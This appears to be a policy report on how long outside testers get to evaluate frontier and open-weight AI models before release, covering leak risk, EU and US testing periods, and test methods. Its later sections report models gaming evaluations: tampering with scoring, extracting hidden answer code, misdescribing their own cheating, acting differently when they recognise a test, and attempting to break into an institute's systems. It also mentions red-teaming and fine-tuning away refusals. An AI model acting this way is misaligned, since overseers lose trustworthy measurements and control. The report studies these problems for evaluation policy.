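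These cases also show roughly how long an institute takes when it has the weights and no launch date to meet. Testers often get about a week before a hosted launch, whereas these reports came three to five weeks after release. Some of that time presumably went on writing and official clearance. But CAISI did not do everything that the weights allowed. It tested GLM-5.2 only with its trained refusals in place, so its results on safeguards show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. A full study of altered versions would have taken longer.

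CAISI could not have insisted on earlier access. A Chinese company has obvious reasons not to give an unreleased model to an American government laboratory, and the US government has little power to make it do so. Those reasons don't apply to American developers, but the Trump administration's voluntary programme for early review apparently leaves out open-weight models, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (August 2026). The exclusion seems to cover American models, such as those from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI, as well as Chinese ones.

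The article traces the exclusion of open models partly to a campaign by the chip maker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, which defended the value of those models. Small developers may be right to complain about the cost of a review, and publishing a model's weights does let outsiders examine them later. But that examination comes too late to stop the release. A voluntary review that covers hosted models but not open ones gives early scrutiny to the models whose developers can do the most to fix problems after release.

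American companies can still invite outsiders themselves, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. OpenAI had outsiders comment on its adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss and adopted nine of the 17 recommendations in METR's *gpt-oss methodology review* (2025).

### Institutes, contractors and universities

When testing time is short, it matters who gets it. Government institutes have the clearest independence from the developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that CAISI, UK AISI and METR had no financial ties to it or material commercial dependence on it. OpenAI also gave UK AISI access to non-public material, including prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system and the reasoning of the monitoring models. With that information, the institute could look for weaknesses more efficiently than an outsider working from prompts alone. The drawback is that some of CAISI's and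 UK AISI's findings never become public.

Contracted testers examine a wider range of risks. Meta used eight outside organisations for Muse Spark, including Apollo Research, which looked for deception, and the consultancy Deloitte, which worked on biological threats. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and Google DeepMind also pays its testers. Both companies say that payment never depends on the results. Even so, a firm that hopes for another contract may hesitate to tell a client to cancel a launch.

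The developer usually controls what contractors and nonprofits can publish about the period before launch. OpenAI requires testers to get its approval to publish, and cites a METR statement that the company's review had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. Google DeepMind publishes its own summary and decides the final wording. Readers may therefore learn that a tester ran out of time only if the developer agrees to publish that fact.

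The developers named no universities among the testers they listed for the Future of Life Institute, although individual academics may have worked as red-teamers. Universities could bring specialist knowledge that no single contractor has, and they don't depend on repeat business from AI companies. But academic research is slow. The NTIA, a US government agency that has studied open-weight models, quotes an estimate that substantial research on how a model affects society takes weeks, months or sometimes years. If a company gives academics only two weeks before launch, it will mostly get projects short enough to finish in that time.

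Academics who want to study a model's internal workings or retrain it also need deeper access than most developers allow. The simplest way to provide that access is to send them the weights.

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Researchers had to apply and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use, and Meta decided on applications case by case.

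On 3 March, someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files kept circulating. Within about a week of the post, programmers had the smallest model running on ordinary laptops.

Meta had planned to give researchers controlled access to LLaMA, with no date for publishing the weights to everyone, but the controlled period lasted only a week. A researcher who had just received the files could still complete a three-month study of the model's risks, but the results could no longer affect whether the public got it.

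A simple calculation shows why giving out weights gets riskier with more recipients and more time. If each recipient has a chance q of leaking the files in any week, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one leak among n recipients in T weeks is

1 − (1 − q)^(nT).

If each of 50 recipients has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in any given week, the chance of a leak is 18% over a four-week window and 45% over twelve weeks. With five recipients, the twelve-week figure falls to 6%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and real recipients differ greatly in how well they protect files, but a longer window clearly adds more risk when there are more copies.

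A developer that wants a long test with full access should keep the number of copies of the weights small. It could give copies to a few institutes with secure computers, or let testers work on the weights inside its own data centre without taking the files away. Academics could use a supervised fine-tuning service in the meantime. Each arrangement takes staff time to set up, and a team that spends three days getting its software to run on unfamiliar machines loses nearly half of a one-week test.

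The harm from a leak depends on the developer's plans. If the developer was certain to publish in three weeks, it loses at most three weeks of testing and preparation. If it was still prepared to cancel the release, it also loses that choice, possibly before the testers have reported anything.

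## Testing periods written into laws, codes and standards

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives at least 20 business days (four weeks) as an example of enough time for an evaluation. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for companies to voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days with a new model. These two periods for testing before release are almost equally long, but the European figure is a suggested minimum for evaluators, while the American one is a maximum.

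| Rule | Period | What it measures | Whom it binds | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, July 2025 | At least 20 business days, as an example | Time for a team to prepare, run and analyse its tests | Companies that sign the code | Covered if the model poses systemic risk |
| US order, June 2026 | Up to 30 days | Government access before release to trusted partners | Nobody | US open models reportedly exempt |
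| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | None | Neither law sets a length for testing | Developers of the largest models | Covered |
| China's rules on generative AI | None | A number of test questions | Companies that offer a service to the Chinese public | Not directly covered |

### The European 20 days

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks", large-scale harms such as help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice as a way to comply, but following it is not conclusive proof that they have obeyed the Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the code assumed, in a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, that its safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter may still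 influence what people expect of developers elsewhere.

The figure of 20 business days comes from an appendix on the resources that evaluation teams need. Companies must allow enough time to design or adapt the tests, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. According to the appendix, 20 business days or more is appropriate for most risks and methods. This covers a company's own evaluation teams, and the next appendix applies the same standard to the outside evaluators whom companies normally have to involve, so both groups should get about four weeks.

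A company may do without outside evaluators if its model is no more dangerous than an earlier one that already counts as safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The code's example of an early search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. This matches the number given earlier, but here it is the time allowed for evaluators to respond and doesn't set how long anyone tests.

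The four weeks include preparation and analysis, so they measure working time rather than the time between first access and publication. A team with a finished set of tests might need less, and a team inventing a new method could need much more. The code gives the figure as an example, so a company that gives outside testers only a week doesn't automatically break its commitments. It must still describe the resources it gave them in a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. Hardly any outside testers in the published record have had four weeks.

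The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that test models, also sets a minimum of 20 business days in its AEF-1 standard, which binds only those who adopt it. The match with the EU code is weak support for the number, because one set of drafters may have taken it from the other. Evaluators know how long their tests take, but they also have an interest in asking for more time.

### The same four weeks for open weights

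The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies its safety chapter to open-weight models with systemic risk, although the AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some of its duties. Some of the safety rules matter more for published weights than for hosted models. Evaluators must try as hard to bring out dangerous abilities as a realistic attacker would. Companies must also check that their safeguards can withstand fine-tuning by people who want to remove them, and must consider their release plans when choosing those safeguards. The draft suggests holding back the weights at first as one option.

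All this adds work for the developer of an open-weight model, yet the example of 20 days stays the same. The drafters list irreversible harm among the features that can make a risk systemic, but they didn't add testing time to account for it. They also tell companies to withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if its risks prove unacceptable, which is impossible once the weights are published.

The code's rules on theft take account of marginal risk, since a company need not follow them for a model that is less capable than one already free to download.

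The AI Office may receive the full evidence too late to affect an open-weight release. Companies normally submit their safety report by the day the model is released. A company acting in good faith may submit it up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. Officials could still press for changes to a hosted model during those three weeks, but if the weights were published, thousands of people might have copies before the AI Office had read the test results. The company must, however, have approved its general safety framework at least two weeks before release.

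It is also unclear how the code applies when a developer hosts a model first and publishes the weights later. The developer must complete the full assessment before the model reaches the market, which happens with the hosted release. If publishing the weights counts as a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a new assessment first. But the weights may be the same ones it was already running, so it could argue that it only has to update its report within "a reasonable amount of time". The case for a new assessment is stronger, because the filters and monitoring that made the hosted version acceptable would no longer protect anyone.

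They included no study or calculation to support the 20 days. People also disputed during the drafting whether to require outside evaluation at all. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a law firm's commentary, there were discussions about removing the requirement, but the final version kept it.

The drafters had little science to draw on. EU law requires a measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced, but Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that regulators lack a method for deciding when a demand for an AI evaluation meets that standard. The 20-day period is probably best treated as a guess by people who know the field.

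### The American 30 days

The US order's testing scheme covers only hacking. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reports that an earlier version was partly a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic, its developer, had called too dangerous to release publicly. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the models go to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

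The order gives officials up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it, and sets no length for the partner stage that precedes public release. People often shorten this to "30 days before release", which leaves out the partner stage. If a developer gives officials the full 30 days and partners three weeks, the government first sees the model 51 days before the public does. Another developer could give officials five days and partners two, and still comply. The order guarantees officials no minimum period, and the 30-day figure doesn't give the length of the whole evaluation window.

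The trusted-partner stage resembles the head start for defenders in Commey's model. The developer of an open-weight model could offer such a stage by giving partners hosted access before publishing the weights, which would avoid the risk of the weights leaking from partners' copies.

No company has to take part, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence or permit. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise clients of the law firm Skadden that the order has no penalties for staying out, but that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts or to become a trusted partner for other companies' models.

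The May draft of the order allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to the Washington lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Trump said he rejected it because he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). The order he signed on 2 June set the period at 30 days.

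The two versions were otherwise nearly identical, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The only other notable difference BGR found was that the Secretary of Commerce now had a formal role in the consultations. The 30 days are thus a compromise between the administration, which had drafted 90, and companies that wanted far less. BGR's account gives no technical reason for any of the three numbers. The order came with no argument showing which hacking tests fit into 30 days, though someone might well be able to defend the period that way.

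### An exemption for open-weight models

The order makes no exception for open weights. Officials added one in August, when they turned the order into a working framework. On 3 August, the White House announced that the framework was finished but refused to publish it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The benchmarks and the thresholds for covered models are classified, though the framework as a whole is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

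The next day, officials went through the framework with AI companies. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework, who said that only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for testing and that open models from American companies would be exempt. Three anonymous sources told Politico the same thing, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News released *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so the public could not yet see the exemption's exact wording or any official reason for it.

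The press reports suggest some reasons for the exemption. Ramkumar presents it as part of an attempt to make AI safe without slowing innovation. Dahlkamp and colleagues mention that open models don't yet match the best American ones, and that the administration fears losing the technology race to China if it regulates heavily.

The gap in capability is a poor reason to exempt open models. If they fall short of the hacking threshold, they are already excluded, so the exemption matters only when an open model becomes capable enough to qualify, which is when an early look would be most valuable. Protecting innovation is a better reason, since a month's delay can be expensive for a small company. But the scheme is voluntary, so a company that couldn't afford the delay could decline.

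Although the makers of closed models can decline the review, they may feel pressure to accept it. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if someone later raised safety concerns about the model. Open-weight developers do not face that pressure because they are exempt.

The Japanese technology site クラウド Watch, in *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), called the exemption for open models a strange place to draw the line. Tech Policy Press argued for reviewing open models too. 新华网, the website of China's state news agency, reports in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that open models could face review later if their abilities jump. Such a review would help only if someone measured the jump before the developer published the weights.

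### Laws that leave the length to the developer

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The largest of these developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of the assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law covers models with published weights as well as hosted models, but sets no minimum testing period.

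The law could still make a company's own promise enforceable, because a large developer faces a penalty if it breaks its published framework. If the framework promised 60 days of testing before any publication of weights, the developer would be legally bound to test for that long, at least until it amended the framework. A company that wants to stay flexible will avoid committing to a specific period.

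New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but lets them decide how long to test.

China's rules set a minimum number of test questions rather than a minimum testing time. Since 2023, a company has needed a security assessment and a registration with the authorities to offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A 90% pass mark may be enough for everyday content, but it can't rule out a rare and dangerous ability. The rules apply to whoever runs the service, so they don't directly cover a company that uploads weights for others to run.

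### Proposals for a national rule

Congress could replace the American state laws with a national one. Around the time of the June order, a bipartisan group released a discussion draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If such a law set no testing period, it could remove disclosure duties imposed by the states without giving testers more time.

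In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a federally overseen standards body that would test the most capable models together with government agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review "up to 30 days before release", according to the plan as Clark quotes it in *Import AI 465*. The arrangement could become formal once the tests had proved effective.

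Hassabis's plan counts its 30 days back from release, while Trump's order counts them back from a trusted-partner stage, so officials could get their first look at a model later under his plan. Both periods are maximums. Hassabis published the plan a month after the order and may have borrowed its number. Google would also be among the companies under review. But he makes the formal stage depend on evidence that the tests work, which could also show how long they take. To protect open-weight releases, the plan would need to count the 30 days back from the publication of the weights, because a review before the hosted launch might not include altered versions of the model.

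In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build its successor. The wait does not apply to release, so a developer could follow the proposal and still publish the model's weights on the first day.

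## What testers can find in days, in weeks and in months

Neither the European 20 days nor the American 30 came with an explanation of how long particular tests take, but testers' own reports give some of this information. A model can answer a prepared set of questions in days, people trying to break its safeguards usually get a few weeks at most, and an experiment with human participants can take a whole summer. Extra money shortens some of these tests a great deal and others hardly at all.

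### Benchmarks and red-teaming

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a program, often another AI model, can score. According to miclchen, SecureBio ran its biology tests on two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. A developer with enough computers can run many copies of a model at once, so thousands of short questions take almost no longer than a few dozen.

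Testing takes at least as long as the slowest single task. In MLE-bench, an AI agent, a model that uses tools to work through a job in many steps, enters old machine-learning competitions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a time limit of 24 hours for each competition, and up to 100 hours in some experiments. Thirty competitions at 24 hours each take a month if they run one after another, or a day if they all run at once, and adding more machines can't shorten that day.

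Benchmarks are good for comparing a model with its predecessors, but only until the tests become too easy. OpenAI's standard test for answers that break its content rules became so easy that it no longer showed small changes in safety, and the company had to write a harder one. Scores also depend on how much computing the testers allow. UK AISI found that raising the usual caps changed which tasks agents could solve, so a quick run with low caps may understate a model's abilities.

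In red-teaming, testers choose their own line of attack. More than 400 outsiders spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5 before its launch, only about 12 hours each. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to get help planning violent attacks. They compared GPT-5's answers with those of the older o3 without knowing which was which, and rated GPT-5 the safer model 65% of the time.

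Two other outside groups spent two weeks on prompt injection, trying to give the model hidden instructions. They reported 47 findings, ten of them notable. OpenAI changed some of its safeguards before release and planned more work afterwards. That plan was reasonable for a hosted product but would be a poor one for published weights.

Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had more than 70 of its experts test successive checkpoints of GPT-5 for several weeks. They also used software to hold almost a million hostile conversations with the model. Generic attacks in a single message rarely worked, but attacks tailored to the model and spread over several messages sometimes did. Tailored attacks take more effort to develop, so a very short test will tend to miss them and make the model look safer than it is.

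### Long tasks and the records they leave

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete by itself. It tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model that OpenAI released in November 2025, on 170 tasks, and human contractors had timed themselves on most of them. METR then estimated the task length at which the agent succeeded half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. The estimate was about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 minutes to nearly six hours.

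The evaluation took two weeks, but METR lost much of that time. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November OpenAI told METR the second one was final. A day later OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. Except where it refers to an early checkpoint, the published report uses results collected after the warning, so METR produced its main figures in about a week.

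Very long tasks are harder to fit into a testing period. METR tried two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and staff scored the results by hand. The model failed all five attempts at each project, across two checkpoints. METR had very few other tasks of that length. This problem is growing because newer models can work alone for much longer. With one such model, OpenAI found that tests designed for shorter jobs may miss unwanted actions. It concluded that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, and that developers should combine testing with monitoring and the ability to stop a model or roll it back. Developers that publish weights have to rely on testing alone, because they can't monitor, stop or roll back the copies other people run.

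Testers also have to check what the agent did in each run, using a transcript that records the model's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. METR had an AI monitor read 385 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for signs of cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers judged that 14 of those were real cases. Counting the 14 as failures cut the estimated time horizon by about an hour, from 3 hours 48 minutes. A tester who skipped this check would have reported a figure nearly 40% too high.

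Automated monitors read quickly, but they mostly find what they were designed to look for. During METR's three weeks with GPT-5, a monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). But people who read some of the transcripts then noticed that the model sometimes recognized it was being tested and changed its approach accordingly.

### New behaviour, new test

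So far the testers had most of their material ready. When a model does something that existing tests can't measure, they have to design a new test, check that it works and then run it. The 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard are meant for substantially new systems.

Apollo Research had at most eight working days to test Claude Opus 4.6 between receiving its first checkpoint and the launch. According to Anthropic's system card, the model often remarked in preliminary runs that it was being tested, and Apollo thought it could learn little more about the model's real inclinations without substantial new experiments. Developing these would have taken "a significant amount of time", according to the card, as quoted by miclchen, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. That was probably the right decision, because a clean result from the old tests would have looked reassuring without showing much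 about those inclinations.

Time limits can also rule out a better test before anyone proposes it. When METR reviewed OpenAI's plans for testing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked only for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, which excluded longer experiments (METR, 2025).

Some tests require more than extra time. METR had looked at whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but it left most of that question out of its next assessment, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had come to think that a convincing answer might require much closer collaboration with the developer, which another month of ordinary access would not have provided.

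### Trials with human participants

An uplift study directly tests whether people do better work with a model by comparing people who have AI help with people who don't. A benchmark can show that a model can answer questions correctly, but not that it improves people's work.

METR ran a trial with sixteen experienced programmers who were working on their own open-source projects. For each of 246 tasks, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools from the first half of 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it was speeding them up. In a follow-up, METR gave some of the tasks to an AI agent. Its code often passed every automated check but very rarely passed human review. A benchmark that used only the automated checks would have made the agent look much better.

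The research group Active Site ran a larger biology trial from June to August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to carry out a series of practical tasks. One group could use AI models, and the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

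Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial can't rule out that AI gives a moderate advantage. A more precise answer would take more participants, benches and supervisors, but not necessarily more weeks. Such a trial takes weeks because novices need time to learn and to do the laboratory work. The results came out about half a year after the trial ended.

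Both trials studied AI tools that were already in use. Among recent models, GPT-5 apparently had the longest published access period for outside testers, according to miclchen, and METR first received it four weeks before launch. The biology trial took much longer than that, even without the months of analysis that followed. Developers who want this kind of evidence before they publish weights will have to start the trial on an earlier model or delay publication by a few months.

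### The testers' complaints

METR stressed in its report on o3 and o4-mini that it had tested the models in "only three weeks", and OpenAI summarised METR's other reservations in the models' system card. In one task, METR asked o3 to make software run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts the model tampered with the scoring instead. METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs, but warned that sandbagging might not be visible in outputs. Detecting it would probably require access to the model's internal reasoning. METR also thought that tests of a fully trained model can support only limited assurances about safety, and suggested testing during development.

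OpenAI gave METR GPT-5's reasoning from some tests and answered questions about how the model was trained. METR was much more confident in its conclusions than in earlier evaluations, more because of this information than because of the time it had. It still had no rigorous safeguard against a model that deliberately underperformed. As models come closer to dangerous abilities, METR expects to need far more thorough methods, perhaps including further training to bring those abilities out.

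METR also pointed out that its access came too late for the risks it was studying. If GPT-5 had been able to sabotage research or spread by itself, the danger would have begun when OpenAI's staff first used it, or when someone could first have stolen it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had already argued for this reason that companies should test earlier. The argument applies less to misuse by people who download published weights, since that can't start until publication. METR accepts that testing before release can prevent many such harms. Still, a developer that starts early will have more time for the slow tests.

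The best-known complaint about short testing times appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025, a few days before OpenAI released o3. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, reported the newspaper's finding that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 had six months of testing, and that people involved in the newer tests described them as less thorough and under-resourced. They also said that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, which involve further training on specialised data, only on older and weaker models.

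One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing, a remark Windows Central also reported. If so, a two-week test would have missed them. But this is one person's recollection, and GPT-4's testers had to work out much of their method as they went. Someone testing a similar model today could look for the same capabilities on the first day. The remark is better evidence of how long it can take to find unexpected capabilities, which nobody has a test for yet and which each more capable model may bring.

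OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said the checkpoints it tested were nearly identical to the final models, and that no agreed standard requires testing models after further training.

The claim about efficiency is plausible for benchmarks but much less convincing for the work that OpenAI's critics said was missing, such as building custom datasets and hiring specialists. Not every tester was limited to "days", either. By OpenAI's own count, METR had 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, though that is still far less than six months.

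### Models that cheat

A quick result can be wrong because the model found a way to pass without doing the task. In July 2026 UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported on tests in which a model has to hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. Every model sometimes broke the rules about what it could attack, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* counts five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The true rates may be higher, because the institute relied on an AI monitor that can miss cases.

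A setup mistake made one test impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. Testers of such models therefore need secure equipment as well as good questions, and that equipment takes time to set up.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. When UK AISI asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. So the institute's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing any measure of capability. They say this delays reliable results, and they worry that faster releases will leave too little time for the reviews. The US institute, CAISI,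 has built an AI tool to search its old transcripts for cheating.

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how bad this can get. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates of the model's 50% time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
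|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the range around the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of others, based on scores OpenAI had shared and the general trend. Repeating the same tasks for another two weeks would probably have produced more cheating. METR needed tasks that were harder to cheat on, and those take time to build.

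### Models that recognise a test

In its reasoning, GPT-5 once correctly named the METR task it was working on, though at other times it guessed wrong. Apollo Research ran the same model through 26 evaluations, with more than 4,600 samples in total, and found deceptive actions in about 4% of them, half the rate for o3. But GPT-5 was less likely to show signs of recognising the test in runs where it acted covertly. OpenAI treats this as some evidence that the model's behaviour depended partly on whether it thought it was being tested. This is only a correlation, and the model also schemed in some runs after considering that it might be in a test. Still, it is not known how much of the improvement over o3 was real.

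Testers find it hard to hide a test from a capable model. UK AISI put an AI agent in a sealed environment and tried to conceal where it was. The agent named the institute, identified one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. More realistic tests would help, but they take longer to build, and a model may come to recognise them too.

In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's fairly open bad behaviour reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't settle whether that has happened, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Longer testing with the usual access would not settle it either.

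### How to shorten the work

The easiest way to save time is to prepare the tests before the model arrives. When METR received GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it already had its tasks, human completion times and a list of questions for OpenAI. It sent the questions on the second day and had answers to the most important ones five days later. The answers reassured METR on points that would have been slow to test, such as whether OpenAI had trained the model in a way that would make it hide its reasoning. However, METR saved some of that time by accepting the answers without independently verifying them.

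Earlier checkpoints also help testers, though results from them may not hold for the final model. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5. With GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR studied an earlier checkpoint's failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. It could then check how much those tasks affected the final model's score. Testers who get only the final version have to spend some of their testing time finding such faults.

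Extra staff and computers help most with work that divides easily, such as running benchmarks and reading transcripts. Testers can also be more selective about what they run. UK AISI has published a tool, optstop, that stops a test once its result is precise enough and keeps going where the result is still uncertain.

AI can do a growing share of the work. AI monitors now read transcripts, and UK AISI has built an automated attacker that finds ways past even the best-defended systems. Agents that can write software for a day or more could presumably build much of a new test. People still have to decide what the test should measure and check the results. Nearly half of the alarms from METR's cheating monitor were false. Using AI agents in tests also carries risks. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, UK AISI found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations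 without permission, and it then had to improve the security of its testing systems.

### Tests that can't be hurried

Adding novices to a trial doesn't make each one learn faster, so a trial that gives them two months to acquire a skill can't be done in two weeks with four times as many people. Similarly, running more agents at once doesn't shorten a test in which each agent works on a 100-hour job. Repairs also have to happen in order. If testers find a fault and the developer retrains the model, the testers have to test the new version, and they may find another fault.

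A developer can still shorten the evaluation window by running the slow tests on an earlier model and leaving a margin for improvement. METR did something similar in November 2025, when it extrapolated the trend in OpenAI's models under pessimistic assumptions and projected a time horizon of at most about 13.5 hours by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short to pose the dangers it was studying, so it could draw some conclusions about models that didn't exist yet.

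The projection assumed no major breakthrough. Two months after the date it covered, METR's standard method put GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, while its other ways of counting gave figures far above 20 hours. METR had updated its tasks by then, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a margin is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. Anyone who wants to use an older model's uplift trial to justify publishing a new model's weights would also need a quick way to confirm that the new model isn't much more capable.

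| Test | Documented time | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | 8 days for two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 | What a model knows, and how it compares with older ones | Anything that nobody wrote a question about |
| Red-teaming | 2 weeks for prompt injection in GPT-5; several weeks for Microsoft's team | Ways around the safeguards | Attacks that take longer to develop |
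| Long agent tasks | 2 to 3 weeks at METR | How long a job the model can finish alone | Performance on jobs longer than the tasks |
| Reading transcripts | Part of METR's same 2 to 3 weeks | Cheating, and signs that the model recognises a test | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down |
| Building a new test | Often 20 business days or more for a novel system, according to AEF-1 | Behaviour that existing tests can't measure | Behaviour that nobody has thought to look for |
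| Uplift study | June to August 2025 for the biology trial, then about half a year to publication | Whether people do better with the model | Small effects, and the abilities of later models |

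## Testing the worst case before release: gpt-oss and Inkling

In most of the tests described above, testers used the model as its developer had built it. That is often enough for a hosted model that customers can't fine-tune. A developer that plans to publish the weights also needs to know what an outsider could train the model to do. The most direct way to find out is for the developer to do the harmful training in private and measure the result.

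OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two models whose weights it published on 5 August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts, a measure that applies only to the version they released.

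A test should imitate the most capable attacker the developer considers plausible, not the typical user. Most people who download a model never alter it, but as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* explains, a skilled team can remove the safeguards once and upload a version that anyone can run. Z.ai, one of the framework's two authors, had commissioned no independent tests of GLM-5 for dangerous abilities.

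### An attacker with millions of dollars

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and good equipment for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful answers. The attacker could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $4 million. This is within the attacker's budget, so the limit must be more about expertise than money.

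The researchers tested two fields, biology and hacking. They left out a third danger that OpenAI tracks, AI that speeds up AI research, because they judged gpt-oss to be well short of the danger level and doubted that a little extra training would change that.

Wallace and colleagues first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without harming its general abilities. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in each field. They trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on hacking competitions. They used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few attackers could match. They published only an outline of the procedure and kept the altered weights private.

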